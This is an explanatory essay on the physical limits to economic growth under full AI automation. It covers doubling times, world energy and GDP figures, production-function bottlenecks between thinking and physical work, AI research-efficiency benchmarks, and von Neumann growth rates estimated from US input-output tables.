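# Physical limits on economic growth under advanced AI

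## Growth rates, ceilings and speed limits

Physical limits on economic growth come from matter, energy, machines and time. A steel mill takes years to build. The Earth's crust holds a finite amount of copper, sunlight reaches the ground at a fixed rate, and a planet can shed heat only so fast. An economy with good ideas and plenty of money can still run into any of these limits.

The physicist Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth* that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill all expected growth to end. They regarded land as the scarce resource and did not foresee fossil fuels. The 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* modelled how population, farming, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another, and under most assumptions the model ended in collapse before 2100. Economists criticised the report heavily and many people now remember it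 as a failed prediction, though Murphy thinks it is too early to call it one.

Today the supply of human labour limits production. If AI could do the thinking cheaply, and robots under its control could do the manual work, labour would no longer limit production, but physical constraints would remain. What would limit growth in the first years after AI becomes very capable, and what would eventually limit it once the economy has become very large?

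### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy grows exponentially when it adds the same fraction of its own size in every period, so that a bigger economy adds more. If output starts at Y₀ and grows continuously at a rate g per year, then after t years it is

Y(t) = Y₀ × e^(gt),

where e is about 2.718. Output has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which happens when gt equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). The doubling time is therefore 0.693/g years. At 2% a year, g is 0.02 and output doubles in about 35 years. At 0.7 per year it doubles in about one year.

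A continuous growth rate of 0.7 per year is faster than "70% a year" in the everyday sense, because each addition to output starts growing immediately. After twelve months, output is 101% higher (e^0.7 is 2.01). An economy that ended each year 70% larger than it began would need 1.3 years to double. The distinction hardly matters at ordinary rates, because a continuous 2% comes to 2.02% over a year.

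| Continuous growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for one further factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 years | 350 years | 115 years |
| 0.03 | 23 years | 230 years | 77 years |
| 0.10 | 7 years | 69 years | 23 years |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.70 | 1 year | 10 years | 3.3 years |

Everyone alive has grown up with growth near the top of this table. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky uses 2% a year as a rough figure for the most developed economies, and points out that growth of a few percent a year began only a couple of centuries ago, after thousands of years of civilisation. Single industries can grow much faster than the whole economy. Solar power generation rose by about 30% in 2025, according to the *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, an annual survey by the Energy Institute, the energy industry's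 professional body. At that pace, output doubles every 2.6 years, but solar still supplied only 8.7% of the world's electricity.

### Speed limits and ceilings

A speed limit caps how fast the economy can grow, and a ceiling caps how large it can become. For bacteria in a dish, the time a cell takes to divide sets the speed limit, and the amount of food sets the ceiling.

An industrial economy's speed limits come from the time and material that machines need to make more machines. Its ceilings come partly from stocks, such as ore and coal, which mining depletes, and partly from flows, such as sunlight, which last for billions of years but arrive at a rate nobody can raise. Capturing a flow also uses up stocks because, as Murphy notes, the equipment for harvesting renewable energy needs non-renewable materials.

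The practical importance of a ceiling depends on how fast the economy is growing. Suppose that some resource limits the economy to about a thousand times its present size, or roughly ten doublings. At 2% growth a year, reaching that limit would take about 350 years, and most people would reasonably leave the problem to their descendants. If the economy doubled every year, it would get there in ten years. There would also be little warning, since the economy would be only an eighth of its maximum size after seven years and half after nine.

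Fast growth also makes the exact height of the ceiling less important. If the ceiling is ten times higher than estimated, growth at 2% a year takes 115 more years to reach it, but annual doubling takes little more than three. Karnofsky considers an extreme ceiling based on the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at 2% would reach it in about 8,200 years, annual doubling in about 250 and monthly doubling in 20.

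Growth would probably slow before the economy reached its maximum size, because a single input can run short much earlier. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Other energy sources could replace fossil fuels, but at today's production costs, the limit on oil would still slow growth in the rest of the economy.

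### Energy, power and the size of the world economy

Many of the physical limits on growth are limits on energy, which is measured in joules. Lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses or delivers energy, and it is measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt lamp uses 36,000 joules in an hour. For the whole world, the convenient units are the exajoule (EJ), which is 10^18 joules, and the terawatt (TW), which is 10^12 watts. One terawatt for a year is about 31.6 EJ.

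The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 EJ, up 1.7% on the year before. That is an average of about 19 TW, or roughly 2,400 watts for each of some 8 billion people, while a human body at rest uses about 100 watts. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives a higher total from the International Energy Agency (IEA) of 655 EJ, or about 21 TW. Statistical bodies differ in which fuels they include and how they convert different sources into a common unit. A figure of 20 TW is accurate enough for calculations about thousandfold growth.

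Electricity figures usually come in terawatt-hours, which are easy to confuse with terawatts. A terawatt-hour is the energy that one terawatt of power supplies in one hour. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 3.3 TW, or about a sixth of total energy supply.

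The *Statistical Appendix* (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates, or $210 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the IMF's October data, puts the 2026 total above $128 trillion at market rates. The world economy grew by 3.5% after inflation in 2025, and the IMF's October forecast for 2026 is 3.1% (ABC News, 2026). At 3.1% a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years.

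### Physical output and GDP

The dollar total rises by about 8% between those two years, while real growth in 2026 is 3.1%. Most of the gap comes from changing prices and exchange rates, a mild case of a problem that becomes severe when growth is very fast. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026), a public data series, defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the sum of the value that all producers add, plus product taxes and minus subsidies. GDP therefore depends on prices, whereas physical output is the quantity of goods, materials and energy that an economy produces, whatever they sell for.

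A simple example shows how much the two can differ. An economy makes 100 machines and 100 haircuts a year, and each sells for a dollar. Automation then raises the output of machines a thousandfold and cuts their price to a thousandth, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same. Total spending is still $200. Output has grown 500-fold if measured at the old prices, but has only doubled at the new ones. If the change came gradually, a statistical office that updated its price weights every year, as many do, would report growth of something like 32-fold. All three figures are correct measures of the same change.

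For this reason Binder does not convert physical growth into GDP, arguing that an automated economy would upend the prices on which the conversion depends. He adds that military power and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds, whatever the dollar price. Physical output is also hard to express as a single total, because tonnes of steel can't be added to kilowatt-hours. The simplest growth calculations avoid this problem by assuming that every product grows at the same rate, so one number describes them all. When the mix of products changes, "physical output" is less precise, and it is safer to name the quantity, such as robots, steel or terawatts.

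Energy use is a rough guide to physical output, and it has grown more slowly than GDP. Over the past 75 years world energy demand grew six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, by the Energy Institute's figures. That is about 2.4% and 3.5% a year, and a unit of output now takes less than half the energy it did at the start of the period. Murphy treats GDP growth as the sum of energy growth and the rate at which energy per dollar falls, roughly 2% plus 1% in recent decades. The pattern was similar in 2025, when energy demand rose by 1.3%, energy per unit of GDP fell by nearly 2%, and GDP rose by 3.1% in the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* (the IMF's figure for GDP growth is 3.5%).

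Economic value can grow without matching growth in energy or materials, which is called decoupling. A ceiling on energy therefore limits GDP less directly than it limits physical output. Murphy argues that such a ceiling would stop GDP growth too before long, but that conclusion depends on further assumptions about prices and what people want to buy.

### The premise of full automation

Forecasts of very fast physical growth depend on the assumption of full automation, in which AI and robots can do all the mental and physical work that production needs. Without it, the supply of workers limits growth. If a country with full employment doubled its number of factories, it would not have enough workers to run them, and a person takes about two decades to raise and train. As Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers". Extra machines would soon stand idle, so there is little reason to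 build them. Binder gives this as the main reason why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

Under full automation, factories can build the robots that replace workers. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a person who costs $30 an hour. He calculates that it would save its purchase price in wages after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. He leaves out electricity, repairs and the computing that the robot's AI would need, and assumes that the robot can do the job. Still, even a payback time ten times as long would be little more than a year, which is very good for industrial equipment. The economy could then reinvest its output in more factories and more robots to staff them, and growth would compound at whatever pace the machines could copy themselves. Binder estimates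 from data on US industry that the economy would double roughly every year.

The premise concerns work such as construction, machining and assembly. Whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast factories can build factories. Binder's version requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and assumes that such an AI could run both machinery and office software. It does not require new technology or superintelligence.

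He argues for that second step on grounds of both skills and hardware. Doing every remote job would already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, because remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation. Industrial arms have exceeded human strength and precision for more than half a century, but lacked vision and intelligence. Human operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. This is good evidence that machines under competent control can do skilled work, but weaker evidence that they can do it as fast and as cheaply as a person on the spot, because remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not be present.

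The growth calculations, including Binder's, assume an economy that has already fully automated its production. AI in late 2026 has not reached that point. AI systems now produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but the economy has few autonomous robots. Writing in August 2026, Binder judged current systems "not close to AGI" and reported that attempts to automate his own job had failed. He gives no date for AGI, saying that no one knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

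## When slow physical work holds back fast thinking

AI may learn to do nearly all office work well before robots can lay pipes or wire a house. Davidson and Hadshar expect this order in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note. Office work is done on computers and leaves plenty of records for AI to learn from, whereas data about physical tasks are expensive to collect. For some years, then, an economy could have almost unlimited thinking but only about as many builders, machines and laboratories as it has now. A car company could redesign an engine overnight, but it would still have to cast the parts and test them. How much more such an economy would produce depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else.

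### Thinking and physical work in a production function

A production function gives the output that an economy gets from any combination of inputs. Economists often use one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For thinking, T, and physical work, P, it is

Y = [a × T^r + (1 − a) × P^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight a sets how much thinking matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes T^a × P^(1 − a), and more thinking can raise output without limit.

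Take equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit of each input. Then r is −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1/(0.5/T + 0.5/P),

which starts at 1. Ten times as much thinking gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8. With unlimited thinking the first term vanishes and output is 1/0.5, so it only doubles. The arithmetic is the same for a project that takes six months to design and six months to build. Designing it ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 6.6, and instant design still leaves six months of building.

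The table shows output relative to today when only thinking increases, again with equal weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Most published estimates of σ are for a different pair of inputs, capital and labour. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a literature survey with a mean estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Unlimited thinking raises output by about a third if σ is 0.3, but about a hundredfold if σ is 0.87.

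In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, AI researcher Kording and economist Marinescu (2025) take an estimate of how easily capital and labour replace each other in manufacturing (the elasticity of substitution) and apply it to thinking and physical work. They expect the benefits of extra AI to level off. In a school, for example, AI can improve the teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a room where children can learn. They also say that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as when video calls replace business trips. This would raise the elasticity, so estimates from past data may be too low for an economy that has had time to reorganise around cheap thinking.

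### Weak links in the US economy

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole US economy. They treat production as many necessary tasks, so the scarcest task limits total output. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, which means that doing more of one task makes up for little of a shortage in another. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms automate it once machines become cheaper.

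Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, averaged 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Within a given task, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, and people hardly improved at all. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped moving tasks from people to machines after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving at their actual pace.

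This result depends on knowing which tasks firms automated and when, which the authors' industry data do not record. They therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The authors call the measurement "heroic". If automation really went half as fast, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1 points, and little of the result remains.

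Better evidence for weak links comes from computing, the closest historical precedent for a sudden abundance of thinking. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell even as businesses used far more of it, as an elasticity below 1 predicts.

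Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some group of tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. If all the thinking that people do at work accounts for one third of GDP, making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by half at an elasticity of 0.5, or by a little under a fifth at 0.3.

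Their projections add a feedback loop, in which automation speeds up research and research produces better machines. One projection assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of US business. Growth then rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. This second projection starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so if it were right, growth should already be visibly faster than in the past.

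The model produces an impossible result, infinite income, because its only weak links are tasks that need people. Its equations leave out ore, energy and the time it takes to build a factory, so nothing limits growth once machines can do everything. If about 3% of tasks always need people, growth instead eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the authors assume people improve. In the slower projection, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which one was coming.

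### AI in coding and in the productivity figures

Coding is the work that AI has changed most, but by the calculation above, even unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Spread over five years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to detect in national statistics.

US output per hour worked was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019, and it fell slightly over the past year.

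The third quarter on its own looks much stronger. The Reuters journalist Mutikani (2026) reported in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% and GDP at 4.3%. But the first estimates were 3.6% and 3.4%, and quarterly productivity figures are volatile. Mutikani adds that economists expect large productivity gains from spending on AI, which suggests they do not think most of the gains have arrived.

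The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels looked for its effects by comparing industries where many firms use AI with the rest (*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, 2026). After 2021, total factor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than earlier trends would predict. When they classified industries by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Their data end in 2023, before AI systems wrote most of the code at any leading company.

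Weak links could explain the contrast between coding and GDP, but so could slow adoption, because most firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI. The statistics so far are not enough to separate the two explanations. The difference matters because slow adoption would delay the gains from AI, while weak links would make them smaller.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Extra intelligence helps much more with some problems than with others, but a production function treats all thinking as one input. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, by analogy with the returns to labour or capital. The return to labour is low, for example, when an air force hires more pilots after running out of planes. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic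 and used to work as a biologist, takes most of his examples from biology.

He lists five things that could hold back even a very capable AI:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a cleverer physicist would have the same measurements.
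- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, and a much better mind could do so only slightly further.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, habits and governments slow down many changes, sometimes for good reasons.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI waiting on animal experiments could develop a way to get the same information from cells in a dish, and one that lacks physics data could design a particle accelerator to collect it. Amodei therefore expects every limit except physical law to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less later.

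For biology, he predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Small numbers of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill is scarce. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for about 25 years. The weakness in this argument is that the overlooked ideas people remember are the ones that turned out to work. An AI in the 1980s would have had to pick CRISPR out from many other curiosities, and testing them would have taken laboratory time.

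Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year. Millions of AI scientists could run many experiments at once, but they could not shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last. He attributes much of the slowness of drug trials to weak drugs. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so only a large, long study can show whether it is worth taking. The COVID vaccines worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. Trials of more effective drugs would therefore be faster, except where the effect takes years to appear, as with treatments for ageing.

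### How far thinking can replace experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI systems on eight machine learning research problems. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

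The best experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Work that took an expert the full 40 hours would take the model about 17. AI systems' efficiency by this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

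Some of the tests directly measured how far extra thinking can reduce the need for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since an experiment with a predictable result is hardly worth running. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, the best models will close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

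These problems were unusually favourable to fast thinking because scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes and gave a clear answer. Hiding the scoring method on four of the problems cut the models' efficiency by roughly half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. None of the 540 AI solutions classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones.

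Experiments in medicine are much slower, and their results are less certain. Even if the 2.3-fold saving carried over in full, a ten-year programme of trials would still take more than four years. Automated laboratories might provide better evidence, but some current tests don't use a real laboratory. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, describes a benchmark in which an AI scientist called Albert has up to 24 hours to work out the hidden rules of a virtual world. Albert's instruments are simulated, partly because connecting it to real ones is difficult. The benchmark can show whether an AI searches for theories sensibly, but not how long it would wait for samples to grow or equipment to arrive.

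### AI-directed human labour

Cheap thinking could also raise physical output by making better use of the people who already do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers who wear cameras and microphones and get constant advice from an AI, which also plans the factory and coordinates large projects. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over, from three sources:

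| Source of the gain | Estimated increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2-fold | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3-fold | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
| More manual workers | 2-fold | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could switch to physical work |

Multiplying the three gives twelve, which Forethought rounds down to about ten. If the change took a decade, output would grow at 0.23 per year and double every three years. The gain would happen only once, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

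Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms owe part of their lead to better workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. They may also have newer machines, which other firms can't get through advice alone. A factory that makes ten times as many goods also needs ten times the materials and, unless its machines were already idle most of the time, more machines. The estimate is more plausible for work such as house repairs, where speed depends mainly on a skilled person with simple tools, than for a steel mill or chip factory that already runs day and night.

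### If one task in twenty still needs people

The switch to manual work in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate illustrates a more general reply to the weak-links argument. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares production to an assembly line. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the line still moves at the speed of the other half. But the people who did the automated tasks can retrain for the remaining tasks. Each of those then has twice as many workers and takes half the time, so the whole line runs twice as fast.

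If machines do 19 tasks out of 20 and everyone moves to the last one, that task gets twenty times as many workers. Output can then grow about twentyfold before the need for human workers limits it. This assumes that no task can substitute at all for another. If some substitution is possible, the gain is larger. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would rise 89-fold with an elasticity of substitution of one third, which they consider pessimistic.

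Jones and Tonetti get much smaller gains mainly because their formula for infinite automation leaves everyone in their old jobs. The table compares the two assumptions when machines produce unlimited output on the automated tasks.

| Tasks that still need people | Workers stay in their jobs (σ = 1/3) | Workers move, no substitution between tasks | Workers move (σ = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5-fold | 20-fold | 89-fold |
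| 10% | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 40% | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |

The last row is the most relevant to an economy with cheap cognitive work and few robots. Kording and Marinescu note that about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. If AI took over all of those jobs and nothing else, 40% of the work would still need people. Output would then rise between 2.5-fold and fourfold if all the displaced workers could move into the remaining jobs. Reducing the share of work that needs people to one task in twenty would require robots that can do most physical work.

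Moving people also helps only where a shortage of people is the problem. Twenty times as many nurses could not finish a two-year drug trial in five weeks, and twenty times as many builders would need more cranes and concrete. The supply of AI workers is also limited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so a shortage of chips could hold back even the automated tasks.

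Clancy has a different objection, based on history. Machines replaced dockers, assembly workers and people who did calculations by hand, and those workers moved to other jobs, as the argument requires. US growth nevertheless stayed at about 2% a year. Clancy suggests that if firms automate 1% of tasks each year while innovation becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel. Growth would speed up only if automation became much faster or reached every task. Besiroglu accepts this but expects AI to meet the condition, because earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. If AI can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of growth at ten times the past rate for at least a decade at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

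In their longer review, Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to growth of 30% a year or more. They judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth, yet they consider it only about as likely as not this century, given AI that can replace people in nearly all work. Shortages of land, energy and machinery are among the objections they take more seriously. They estimate that the economy could grow roughly a hundredfold before land or energy runs short, and argue that this is enough if full automation arrives within 20 years. But a hundredfold increase over 20 years averages only 26% a year, so growth would reach 30% only if it were uneven. They expect it to be uneven, because the last few tasks to be automated are bottlenecks, and most of the gains come once those are removed.

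### How coal replaced land in the Industrial Revolution

An economy can also escape a shortage by finding a substitute for the scarce input. Before the Industrial Revolution, Britain depended on land for food, fuel and animal power. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a 2025 study of how this dependence changed, by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. From 1750 onwards, Britain's population, wages and stock of equipment all grew quickly. If production had still needed as much land, land rents would have risen sharply. They stayed nearly flat, which suggests that land had become less important. The essay attributes this to coal and steam power taking over much of the work that land had done.

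This is good evidence that an economy can overcome a centuries-old limit within a few generations. It is weaker evidence about how fast an economy can grow, since the growth that followed was only a few percent a year. Britain also escaped its shortage of land by using another physical resource, coal. After inventors worked out how to use it, workers still had to mine it and build the engines.

The essay compares land in the past with labour today, but notes that the comparison is incomplete. People do a far wider range of things in an economy than farmland did, and workers' share of income had not fallen much when the essay appeared in the 2020s. In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 52.7% of the value of business output outside farming, the smallest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. A single quarter cannot show that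 AI lowered the share. A more direct test would be to measure how much human labour AI itself still needs, from chip factories to power stations, but the essay's author knows of no serious attempt to do so.

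## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

Under full automation, growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. The output of a single robot factory is a poor guide, because the factory needs steel, motors and electricity. The steelworks needs ore and furnaces, and the company that builds the furnaces needs steel. A useful estimate has to cover the whole supply chain, including the equipment at every stage.

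The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests everything it can. This rate, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest that a fully automated industry could steadily grow with those methods.

### Calculating the von Neumann growth rate

The simplest case is an economy with a single product, a general-purpose machine that can make copies of itself. For each unit of yearly output, the economy uses up a units in production and spends d units on replacing worn-out machines. It also has to hold k machines. If everything grows at a rate g, the stock of machines must grow by gk a year for each unit of output, so

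1 = a + d + gk, or g = (1 − a − d)/k.

If production uses up 0.3, replacement takes 0.1 and k is 1, then g is 0.6 per year and the economy doubles in 14 months. Growth is faster if production uses up less, machines last longer, or each machine produces more.

A real economy has hundreds of products, so each of these numbers becomes a table (a matrix) with a row for every product and a column for every industry:

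- **A** lists what each industry uses up per unit of its output, such as the flour in a loaf.
- **K** lists the capital it has to hold per unit of yearly output, such as the oven.
- **D** lists how much of that capital wears out in a year, again per unit of output.

If x is the list of yearly outputs, then Ax is everything that industries use up, Dx is what they need for replacements, and gKx is the new capital for growth at rate g. With nothing left over for households, these three uses account for all output:

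x = Ax + Dx + gKx, or (I − A − D)x = gKx.

The identity matrix I leaves x unchanged. Both g and the mix of outputs x are unknown. As long as every industry depends on every other, directly or through suppliers, exactly one mix lets all of them produce something and grow at the same rate. The largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹K equals 1/g, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the mix.

A simple example has two industries, one producing material and the other producing machines. Each new machine takes half a unit of material, each unit of yearly output in either industry needs one machine, and nothing wears out. An economy with 150 machines could use 50 to produce material and 100 to make machines. In a year it would produce 50 units of material, enough for 100 new machines. The stock of machines therefore grows at 100/150, or 0.67 per year, and doubles in just over a year. The growth rate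 g is the same at any scale, because making m machines a year takes m/2 units of material and 1.5m machines in use, so m = g × 1.5m and g = 1/1.5.

If 100 of the same 150 machines make material and 50 make machines, the stock grows at only 0.33 per year, compared with 0.67 for the best mix, and three-quarters of the material is wasted. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the best rate drops to 0.57. Running every machine for twice as many hours halves the number needed for the same output and, without wear, doubles the best rate to 1.33.

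### Growth rates from US industry data

Governments collect most of the data for this calculation in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government surveys businesses every five years and takes years to assemble the results, so the latest detailed tables are for 2017.

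Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies von Neumann's calculation to these tables. It covers 398 industries and takes its figures for capital and wear from separate official accounts of equipment and structures. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year and structures 2–4%. Private industry also depends on roads, water systems and public power companies, so Binder adds these to the capital industries need. The total is about $34 trillion, of which $27 trillion is private.

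These totals allow a rough check without any matrices. US GDP in 2017 was a little under $20 trillion, or about $0.57 a year for each dollar of capital. If the country could turn all its output into more capital of the same kind, its capital would grow at a rate of about 0.5 a year, after subtracting 5 to 10% a year for wear. The full calculation gives 0.61 with free labour and plants running as they do today. This rate should be somewhat higher because it is based on the best mix of industries.

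That best mix is very different from the present economy. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Restaurants and hospitals nearly disappear because building factories doesn't require them. These shares are only a rough guide, since they are in present-day dollars and prices would change a great deal along the way. But they do show that the current US economy could not immediately grow at its von Neumann rate.

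### The cost of robots and computing

Making robots and computers also takes machines and materials, so Binder adds two industries to the 398, one that builds robot bodies and one that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes roughly 10 cents' worth of robot.

Every automated worker, physical or mental, also needs computing. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. Because it can run all year, while people work about 2,000 hours, one server could replace about 130 of them. It costs $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, or about 5 cents for each dollar of the replaced workers' yearly wages.

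The table gives the growth rate for four levels of plant use. At "full production", machines are never idle during existing shifts. "Emergency" means running day and night, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last row assumes a theoretical maximum with no stops.

| Plant use | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Ten times those costs | Doubling time at central costs |
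|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.0 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.9 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two rows. Robots can change tools faster than people, but furnaces still have to cool and cutting edges still wear out. The main figure is 0.79 per year, for emergency use and central costs. It is based on new equipment starting work as soon as it is finished, so construction delays would lower it. Poorer ores and any output that people consume would also lower it.

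At central cost estimates, the need to build robots and data centres has little effect on how fast the industry could copy itself. Robot manufacturing takes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, because most of an industrial economy's capital is in buildings, machinery and infrastructure, which it would need with any workforce. Similarly, in the two-industry example, giving each machine a robot operator that takes a tenth as much to build as the machine lowers the rate from 0.67 to 0.61.

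A tenfold increase in the cost of computing makes more difference. In the table, it cuts the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten months to eighteen, although Binder later wrote that it would not affect growth significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so computing could cost more than ten times the central estimate. The first AI systems able to do all human work may also use computers much less efficiently than the brain estimate implies, which would slow growth until computing became cheaper.

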